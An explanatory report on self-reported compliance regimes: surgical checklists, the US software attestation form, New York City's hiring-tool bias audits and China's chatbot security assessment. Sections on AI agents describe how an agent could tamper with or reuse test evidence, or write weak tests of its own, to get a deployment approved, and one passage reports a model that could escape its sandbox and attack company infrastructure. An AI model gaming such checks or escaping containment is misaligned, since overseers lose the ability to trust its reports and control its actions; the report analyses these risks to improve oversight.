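*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. Staff completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. Team introductions, for example, appeared in the records of 96% of operations but on the video of only 7%.

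Some of the checks recorded as missing had taken place. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. Staff had tested the pulse oximeter but rarely announced it, and they counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify. The 47% figure therefore understates how much checking the staff did. It is still a fair measure of whether they used the checklist as intended, since much of the checklist's purpose is to give everyone in the room the same information.

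The Copenhagen videos also show how little one can learn from a yes-or-no record of whether each checklist stage took place. Every team carried out the first two stages at the right time, and 80% carried out the last, but staff said fewer than half of the items aloud. A hospital that kept only such a record could truthfully have reported nearly perfect use. Ontario's hospitals may have been in much the same position.

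This was a small study of one operating room, but other studies had similar findings. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review that included 13 studies of compliance, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases but varied widely in how much of it they completed. They did worst on the final stage, which they performed in under 50% of cases. Hospitals in Colorado had described checklist use as standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) collected direct observations of 854 cases at ten hospitals and found that compliance was incomplete.

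Most studies of the checklist cannot show how much this matters, because they do not record what the teams did. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (Armstrong, Dutescu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% described how teams completed the checklist. In those studies, the checklist was more clearly linked to better communication and safety culture than to fewer complications or deaths.

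A health ministry could adapt Gujarat's backchecks by having outside observers watch a random sample of operations, or recordings of them, and compare what they saw with what the hospital reported. This should make the reports more accurate, especially if inaccurate ones had consequences, but it may not get teams to use the checklist well. *Barriers and facilitators associated with the implementation* (2024), a review of why teams use it poorly, identified surgeons' participation, hierarchy in the operating room, complacency and overlap with existing safety checks as factors. An observer can record that a surgeon did not take part, but someone with authority over the surgeon has to act on that record.

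## The security form for software sold to the US government

From 2024 the US government relied on self-reporting for much of the software it bought, as Ontario had done for surgical checklists. Before a federal agency could use this software, an officer of the company that made it had to sign a form stating that the company followed certain secure development practices. The government dropped the requirement in January 2026.

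### From an executive order to a form

In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to network-management software that several federal agencies used. The weakness was in the supplier's process for building software, which customers could not see. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to this attack and some smaller ones.

President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to describe secure development practices and the White House budget office (OMB) to make agencies follow them. OMB did so in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), which required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from each software producer before using its product. Agencies had 270 days to collect the attestations for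 critical software and a year for the rest.

The standard form took longer to write than the original deadlines allowed, so a second memorandum, M-23-16, tied the deadlines to the form's approval. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the form in March 2024, and the deadlines fell in June and September of that year.

The requirement covered software developed after M-22-18, older products that had since received a major new version, and online services that change continuously. It excluded open-source software and anything else an agency could get free, such as most web browsers. Young (2023), in *Update to Memorandum M-22-18*, explained that users of free products have no chance to negotiate with the producer. The requirement depended on the government's leverage as a paying customer.

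### What the officer signed

The chief executive had to sign, or an employee with authority to bind the company. Earlier drafts had not allowed a designee, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The wording appears in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). The officer attested that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company consistently used four groups of practices:

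- It builds software in secure environments, with protections such as multi-factor authentication, access logs and encrypted credentials.
- It makes a good-faith effort to secure its own code and other companies' components, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It keeps records of where its code and components came from, to the greatest extent feasible.
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a policy for dealing with the ones it finds, and lets outsiders report others.

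All of these describe how the company works, not the product itself. A company could follow its policy on vulnerabilities and still ship software with a serious flaw. Phrases such as "good-faith effort" also leave a lot to the company's judgement, and two honest engineers could disagree about whether a company had made one. Some vagueness was probably unavoidable in a form meant for every kind of software.

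One form could cover everything a company sold. It also applied to future versions of the software until the company notified agencies that it no longer followed the practices. CISA estimated that completing the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The instructions warned that wilfully giving false or misleading information could violate 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a criminal law on false statements to the government. An officer who had asked few questions would be hard to convict, because the statement covered only what the officer knew. But the threat gave cautious officers a reason to ask the engineers for proof before signing, and those conversations may have been the form's most useful effect.

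Instead of having an officer sign, a company could submit an assessment by an outside organisation certified by FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, or approved by an agency. Agencies could require an outside assessment for critical products. Such an assessment was better evidence than a signature, although Gujarat's pollution audits are a reason for caution when the company picks and pays its assessor.

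### When a company could not attest

A company that could not attest to a practice had to identify it, document what it was doing about the risk, and submit a plan with milestones for fixing the gap. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could keep using the software but had to ask OMB for an extension at the same time and attach the plan. If the agency was not satisfied or did not ask for the extension, it had to stop using the software. OMB could also grant temporary waivers in exceptional circumstances.

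It makes sense not to cut off an agency's payroll system over one missing practice. But a company that admitted a gap created more work for itself and its customer than one that simply signed, so signing was the easiest course unless somebody checked the forms.

Many companies seem to have been unprepared. *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form* (Mistry, 2024) reports a survey of just over 100 security professionals, conducted at a conference a month before the first deadline. Fewer than one in five of the affected companies were ready, and 65% of respondents had never heard of the executive order. Mistry works for Lineaje, which sells software security products, and people at one conference are not a representative sample.

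Agencies had trouble too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission apparently lacked forms from some of its suppliers. Its inspector general's office recommended that it obtain them or request the plans instead.

### The plan to check the forms

In early 2025 the government still had no central process for evaluating attestations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It expected each agency to review its own. CISA had opened an online repository for the forms in 2024, but *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, CISA's entry for it in the government's data catalogue, lists the contents as non-public. Outside researchers therefore could not compare a company's attestation with its security record.

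Biden tried to change this in the last week of the administration. Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025) said that some suppliers committed to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities", but gave no examples or numbers. Under the order, new contract terms would require companies to send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form, along with supporting records. CISA would check that every form was complete and continuously test a sample against the records. Companies could respond to adverse results before the National Cyber Director, a White House official, published the results by company and product version. The Director could also refer failures to the Attorney General. King & Spalding, another law firm, took this to suggest that inaccurate attestations might bring legal liability.

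The sampling resembled Gujarat's backchecks, except that CISA would have examined records supplied by the company instead of gathering its own evidence.

The order gave officials until mid-June to review the contract terms and begin changing the purchasing rules. On 6 June 2025, President Trump signed a new order that deleted the whole plan (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the earlier order had "prioritized compliance checklists over genuine security investments". The signed form remained mandatory for another seven months.

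### The repeal and the industry's reply

OMB rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026 by issuing M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, OMB's director, Vought (2026), called the process behind the form unproven and burdensome and wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He added that it had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and set their own security policies. They may still use the form, or require a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

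SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, disagreed. It had not found the attestation "especially burdensome", since a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and would only have to say so. Its main concern had been that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. It also valued having one form for the whole government, and warned that if each agency wrote its own, companies would spend time on custom paperwork instead of on security.

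SAFECode makes the stronger case on cost, at least for the companies it describes. Three hours and 20 minutes is not much for a large software company, even if legal review multiplies it several times. Its reply is weaker against the charge that the form didn't improve security. If mature companies only had to state what they already did, the form changed little at those companies. Most of the benefit would have come from less mature companies, which either adopted the practices they lacked or signed without adopting them. Compliance was also hardest for these companies, and SAFECode offers no evidence about them.

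Vought's contrast between compliance and investment is odd, because multi-factor authentication and vulnerability scanning are security investments. A company that introduced them so that its officer could sign honestly was doing both. The criticism fits much better where a company signed and changed nothing. Checking a sample of forms was the obvious remedy for that, and the administration had already cancelled it. (More checking would also have meant more records to submit, so someone worried mainly about burden could consistently oppose both.)

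The other two reasons have mixed merit. M-22-18 set a minimum and let agencies demand more, including outside assessments and component lists. It therefore did not stop agencies from tailoring their requirements, though it may have used up staff time. The memorandum covered the software inside hardware but not the hardware itself. That seems a better reason to add a hardware requirement than to drop the software one.

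There appear to be no published data showing whether the form made government software more secure. Neither Young, in setting the requirement, nor Vought, in repealing it, cited any. Young had promised that OMB would count the products that fell short and the extensions in force, but those figures would have measured compliance rather than security. CISA's sample would at least have shown how often a company's records failed to support its signature. Any effect on security would have been hard to measure, because only 16 months passed between the final deadline and the repeal, and every agency was under the same rule, which left no obvious comparison group. "Unproven" therefore fairly describes both the form and the policy that replaced it.

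It is uncertain whether, or how quickly, agencies will write their own requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington. SAFECode's worry about inconsistent demands seems realistic, given a separate Pentagon initiative. MeriTalk reported that companies responding to it were unsure what counted as a valid attestation, what evidence it needed and how often they had to provide it. The government is unlikely to bring back a common form soon, since its 2026 national cyber strategy promises to avoid costly checklists, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

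### Attestations that a computer checks

An officer's signature on the form covered a company's practices indefinitely. Software can instead require new evidence before each risky action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. It includes a proof-of-concept program but no trial in a working organisation.

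In one example, an agent has written a new feature and tries to deploy it, meaning to put it into the version that customers use. The agent has no password or key to do this itself, so it must go through a separate program, the hub, which denies requests by default.

The agent first submits a request describing the action it proposes. The hub replies with a random identifier for the request, such as int-7f3a, and a list of the required evidence. The agent sends the identifier to three services, one that runs the automated tests, one that records code reviews and one that scans for security flaws. Each returns a short statement of its findings. The testing service, for example, might report that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code. Each statement also contains the service's name, the identifier and an expiry time, such as 12:05.

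Each service then signs its statement with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. The hub has the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The signature depends on the entire statement, so changing even one digit of the statement makes the signature invalid.

The hub checks that no statement is missing or expired, and that each has a valid signature and the identifier for this request. If so, it compares the contents with a fixed policy, which requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that at least two reviewers approved with no comments left unresolved, and that the scan found no critical or high-severity flaws. If everything passes, the hub deploys the software or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without being noticed.

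The cases below apply these rules to some things that could go wrong.

| Problem | Result of the checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the test coverage from 74% to 94% | Invalid signature | Refused |
| The agent reuses a scan from an earlier request | Wrong identifier | Refused |
| The agent submits the test result at 12:06 | Expired statement | Refused |
| The agent leaves out the code review | Missing statement | Refused |
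| The tests really cover only 74% of the code | Valid statements, but coverage below 80% | Refused |
| The tests would pass whatever the code did | Everything valid | Deployed |
| Two reviewers approve without reading the code | Everything valid | Deployed |

The last two rows show the limit of the method. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed this exact statement, but not that the statement is true or that the test behind it was any good. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signed statement could be false, and the whole scheme depends on his assumption that the signing services are honest and secure. Poor tests are a particular concern with AI agents, because the testing service may truthfully sign that a feature passed its tests when the same agent wrote both.

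The identifier in the example links each statement to a request, but the sample test statement also needs to identify the version of the code that the service tested. A working system would need to include this, perhaps as a digital fingerprint of the code. Otherwise, an agent could test one version and deploy another, a mismatch like the one in Boeing's analysis of MCAS.

Even with these limits, the hub would enforce its requirements far more strictly than most agencies could enforce CISA's form. It would refuse every request with missing evidence, and old evidence would expire without anyone having to report a change. It would not make a particular person accountable, which the form did. The company deploying the software could also own all three services, so separate keys do not make the evidence third-party attestation. An agent could still pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps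 that each meet the policy.

### Testing an agent before it starts work

The hub checks individual actions, whereas *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a check on the whole agent. Before a bank or hospital deployed an agent, the agent would go through simulated cases based on a structured description of the industry's rules, and another AI model would judge its responses. Agents that passed at least 95% of the cases would be approved, those below 80% would be rejected, and a person would decide on the rest. The result would go into a signed certificate with an expiry date, which would also become invalid if the agent's code, its underlying model or the description of the rules changed.

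Linking the certificate to a version would solve the problem of testing one system and releasing another. The pass mark is less convincing, because an agent could fail one of 30 cases, the number Tuan and Sanyal used in their pilot, and still be approved, even if it failed by warning a customer that the bank had reported them for suspected money laundering. Tuan and Sanyal say they have not calibrated the thresholds against real incidents, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. The gate is still a proposed design, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform for it.

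Unlike the software form, the pilot measured how many known faults the tests catch. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. Test cases that the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote from the structured rules exposed only 40% of them when the faulty agents ran. With two other models writing the cases, the figures were 51% and 56%. In the Claude runs, simpler ways of generating cases did somewhat better, at 48% to 57%. The cases based on structured rules also covered only 48% of a checklist of 125 legal requirements, while the proposed certificate would require 95%. A certificate based on these tests could have a valid signature even though the tests missed about half of the faults.

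## Hiring software in New York City and the yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how the tool treats people of each sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but may use the tool whatever they are. On the federal software form, companies had to describe their practices but did not have to measure anything about their products.

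The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) twice delayed the law while it wrote the detailed rules, and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What employers must do

The law covers jobs at a New York office, including part-time attendance, and remote jobs attached to one. It applies whenever a covered tool helps to screen people who have applied for a specific position, but not when software searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance, explains the three main duties:

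- The employer must make sure that an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year.
- It must publish a summary of the latest audit, including the source of the data and the results for each group.
- It must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability laws. Unless one of those laws requires it, the employer does not have to offer human review in place of the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

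An auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor picks and pays them, as Gujarat's factories did with theirs. No official has to read the audit before the employer starts using the tool, so in practice the employer decides for itself whether it has met the audit requirement.

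### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 male applicants (40%) and 24 of 80 female applicants (30%) for interviews. The auditor divides each selection rate by the highest one, which gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

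Employment lawyers usually compare the ratio with 0.8. Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, a lower ratio generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

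The ratio of 0.75 in the example is below that line, but with so few applicants it is weak evidence of bias. Selecting two more women would raise it to 0.81. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. DCWP has not set a standard for statistical significance.

A good ratio can also be misleading. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. At each company, one sex is selected at 0.6 times the rate of the other. In the pooled data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance on pooling because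 merging the data obscures differences between positions as well as between employers.

Applicants who don't state their sex or race cause another problem, because the auditor isn't allowed to infer it. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 80 women, the ratio is 0.875. If it also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for missing data, the audited tools could often violate the four-fifths rule. They also criticise measures that don't match how employers use the tools. For example, the share of women scoring above the median is of little use for judging an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

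### A required report without a pass mark

An employer satisfies the audit requirement by publishing its tool's ratio, whether that ratio is 0.75 or 0.2. DCWP confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result or to stop using the tool. When enforcement began, some news outlets nevertheless reported that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

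There are reasonable arguments against a pass mark. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, small employers would fail by chance, and a low ratio can have a legitimate explanation in the requirements of the job. Other laws still prohibit discrimination. An amendment to New York State's human rights law puts more pressure on employers to act on a bad result. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that a practice with a discriminatory effect must serve a business necessity that no less discriminatory practice could meet.

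These other laws also give employers a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues calculate that a single violation of Local Law 144 could cost up to $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. No federal rule protects employers from having their published audits used against them. A lawyer might therefore advise a company with a bad result to withhold it, even though that breaks the city's law.

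Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even a crude one. This would make an audit more informative about the tool, but it would also give employers with biased tools a stronger reason to claim the law doesn't cover them.

### The search of 391 employers

To find out how many employers were publishing audits, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job applicants might. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered leading internships. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked everything the students found, then emailed the employers and learned of two audits the students had missed.

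In total, the students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both. The sample overrepresented employers of graduates, so the rates could differ for shops or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

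The missing audits don't prove that about 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without one may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but couldn't determine how many were required to.

### How a tool escapes the law

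The difficulty comes from the definition of a covered tool. The software must use machine learning or a similar technique, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, an employer meets the second condition if it does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

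An employer that gives the tool's score 50% of the weight and an interview the other 50% can fall outside the law, but the law applies if the score counts for 51%. Two companies can therefore use the same software on the same applicants, with only one of them needing an audit. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, and recruiters may not know them either, since few people choose between candidates by formula.

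Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that it believed the law did not cover the tool.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Owners of some tools that barely influence hiring would then have to pay for audits. But an inspector would find it much easier to establish whether software produces a score than how much a recruiter relied on it.

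### What auditors said

The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Employers had left out another fifth of the ratios, which the rules allow when a group makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous people.

For a companion study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who work in the auditing industry. In the interviewees' experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These accounts are recollections from people who sell audits rather than a count, but they fit the case of one employer whose audit showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups and had disappeared from its website before the students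 began searching.

The auditors also struggled to get the data they needed. Most employers lease their hiring software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some of the auditors Groves interviewed worried that dishonest firms could use this freedom to select flattering data. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, New York's auditors had no reason to expect that a second team would repeat their measurements.

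### One violation or seventeen

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant who never received a notice has no obvious way to know that a tool was used. The agency received two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026).

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement for those two years and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls that auditors made to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

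DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff may have read the law more strictly than a court would, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. According to DLA Piper, the review covered audits that companies had posted, so it would have missed any company that posted nothing.

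### The law as a first step

Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues conclude that the law is achieving "first steps". They think its main benefit is making employers pause, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, though it still used them elsewhere. That reduces bias from algorithms, but its effect on discrimination depends on how fair the company's recruiters are, and no law requires the company to report that.

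The law has also produced information that would otherwise probably have stayed private. Gerchick and colleagues compiled a public dataset of 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

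The defence that the law is only a first step was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Auditors need time to set up and employers need time to learn the rules of a new law, but time alone won't make employers publish results that could be used in court, or stop them from defining their tools so that the law doesn't cover them. A public collection of audits would be an easy improvement, and wouldn't require the city to decide on a pass mark.

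### Enforcement and new laws in 2026

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, to train its staff, and to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews could matter most, because they would let officials test an employer's claim that the law doesn't cover its software.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that DCWP had gained funding, staff and a research and analytics division under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

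New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The portal should prevent misrouted calls, but it wouldn't help applicants who don't know that software assessed them.

Illinois and Connecticut have chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI. New York City only requires employers to report such effects. However, violations of the Illinois law may not be discovered until people have lost jobs. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, is partly modeled on New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits, according to Washington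 Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut courts may consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers an incentive to test that New York City's law doesn't provide.

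## Chatbots in China and the security assessment before public launch

Unlike New York City, which sets no pass mark for hiring software, China sets several for chatbots and image generators, and officials test these services themselves before a company may offer them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that runs the process, reported that 1,245 services had completed it by 31 October 2026 (CAC, 2026). The published criteria deal mainly with what a model writes or draws, and hardly address whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

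### Which services must file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

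The process has applied more widely than the final wording suggests. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It found that the process generally applied to all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A bank can therefore give its own staff a chatbot that nobody has filed. In *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), the lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) explain two harder cases:

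- A company that builds an app directly on a model already on the register only has to register the app with the local CAC office.
- A company that substantially retrains such a model, or runs an unfiled open model on its own servers for the public, will usually have to file it as a new service.

No published rule fixes how much retraining counts as substantial.

### From the company's tests to the register

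Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for applicants, sets out the steps. A company first gets the form from the provincial CAC office, tests its own model and writes a security assessment report. It submits the report with its privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. (An app built on a filed model needs no security assessment report.)

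The company also gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its content filters on and one without. The requirement is sensible because a filter can hide a model's bad answers until a user finds a way around it.

Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model based on their feedback, then tries again. Once they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national CAC, which repeats the review and the technical evaluation. If the service passes, it receives a filing number and is added to the public register. If it fails at this stage, the company has to file again.

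Article 17 does not describe any of this. It refers to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to 10 working days after launch. For generative AI, officials created a second, stricter procedure alongside the old one. "Practice started first," one lawyer told Bit Wise, and formal law might follow. The lawyers' accounts conflicted. Some said that provincial offices ran their own tests, others said that the offices only forwarded documents, and some had heard that the CAC hired outside agencies to do the testing.

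### The pass marks

The criteria for the security assessment come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies helped draft the standard, which their own models must meet. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups, and companies must write a minimum number of test questions for each type.

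| Group | Types of risk | Questions per type |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

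The company builds three banks of questions and must update them at least once a month. For each test, the assessor draws a random sample from the relevant bank.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
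| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so it cannot pass by refusing every political question. Its answers must also avoid all 31 risks.

A company also may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 96% of 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data must pass a manual check.

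Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 questions checked by hand (93%) and 920 of the 1,000 checked by software (92%). It passes the first test. It also passes the second, because it refuses 287 of the 300 questions it should refuse (95.7%). But it fails the third, because it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%). The service has to meet every criterion, so it fails overall.

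To pass, the chatbot needs to answer three more of the harmless questions. If retraining makes it less cautious in general, it might also answer three more of the forbidden ones. It would then fail for refusing too few of those, only 284, or 94.7%. The limit on wrongful refusals is probably the best feature of the standard, because without it the easiest way to make a model look safe would be to have it refuse harmless questions too, which would make it useless.

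Luck has little effect on the main test. A model that answers only 88% of the bank acceptably has at most about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a random 1,000 questions. A bigger weakness is that the pass marks are averages across all the risks. If a company builds banks of the minimum size, terrorism might account for only 50 of the 2,000 content questions and 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse. A model that complied with every request to promote terrorism but handled everything else perfectly would then score about 97.5% on the first set and 96% on the second, and would probably pass. It would fail if there were a minimum score for each type of risk, like the one Saparning proposes for AI licences.

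### Political content and catastrophic harm

Only three of the standard's 31 risk types are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Others, such as terrorism, pornography and discrimination, are common subjects of content rules elsewhere. But the standard gives extra weight to the "socialist core values" group. The group's eight types make up about a quarter of the list, yet they account for 400 of the 1,130 questions that the standard reserves for particular risks and 1,600 of the 2,500 reserved entries in the keyword library that companies must keep.

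None of the 31 types names weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Instructions for making a bomb might still count as content that other laws prohibit, or as a danger to people's health. Even then, the test would record only whether the model gave a forbidden answer, not whether it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen or spend several hours breaking into a company's servers.

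Work on these risks has so far taken place mostly outside the filing system. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had started building a benchmark, but the concerns it addresses include data leaks and false statements by models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report, goes further and recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report does not represent the position of any government.

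Some companies have also acted on their own. In December, Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax had found its new M4 model could break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. The model could also escape a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version. A week earlier, DeepSeek had published a policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. The filing standard does not require any test that would have revealed what MiniMax found.

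### Tuning a model to the test

One of the standard's suggestions for making models safer is to tune a model on a bank of risky questions and then test it again. This is a reasonable way to train a model to handle such questions well, but the standard does not require the company to keep its training questions separate from its test questions.

For example, a company might tune its model on 1,600 of the 2,000 questions in its bank. If the model then gave acceptable answers to 99% of those but only 70% of the other 400, it would pass comfortably with an overall score of 93.2% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70%). But a user who asked it a risky question it had not seen would get an unacceptable answer 30% of the time. Monthly updates to the bank would narrow the gap only if the company added many new questions, and the standard doesn't specify how many.

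A good score on familiar questions still shows that the company can make its model behave on those questions and has made the effort to do so. Some of that good behaviour will presumably carry over to similar questions. How much carries over is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a study of how far Chinese models' scores fall on unfamiliar questions.

The officials' own tests could provide the missing evidence, much as the unannounced second readings did for Gujarat's pollution audits, but only if the company has never seen the questions. The CAC helps by not publishing them. However, according to Bit Wise, a company may go through several rounds of tuning until the regulator is satisfied. The company learns more about the officials' test from each round of feedback, and unless the questions change every time, it may eventually know that test nearly as well as its own.

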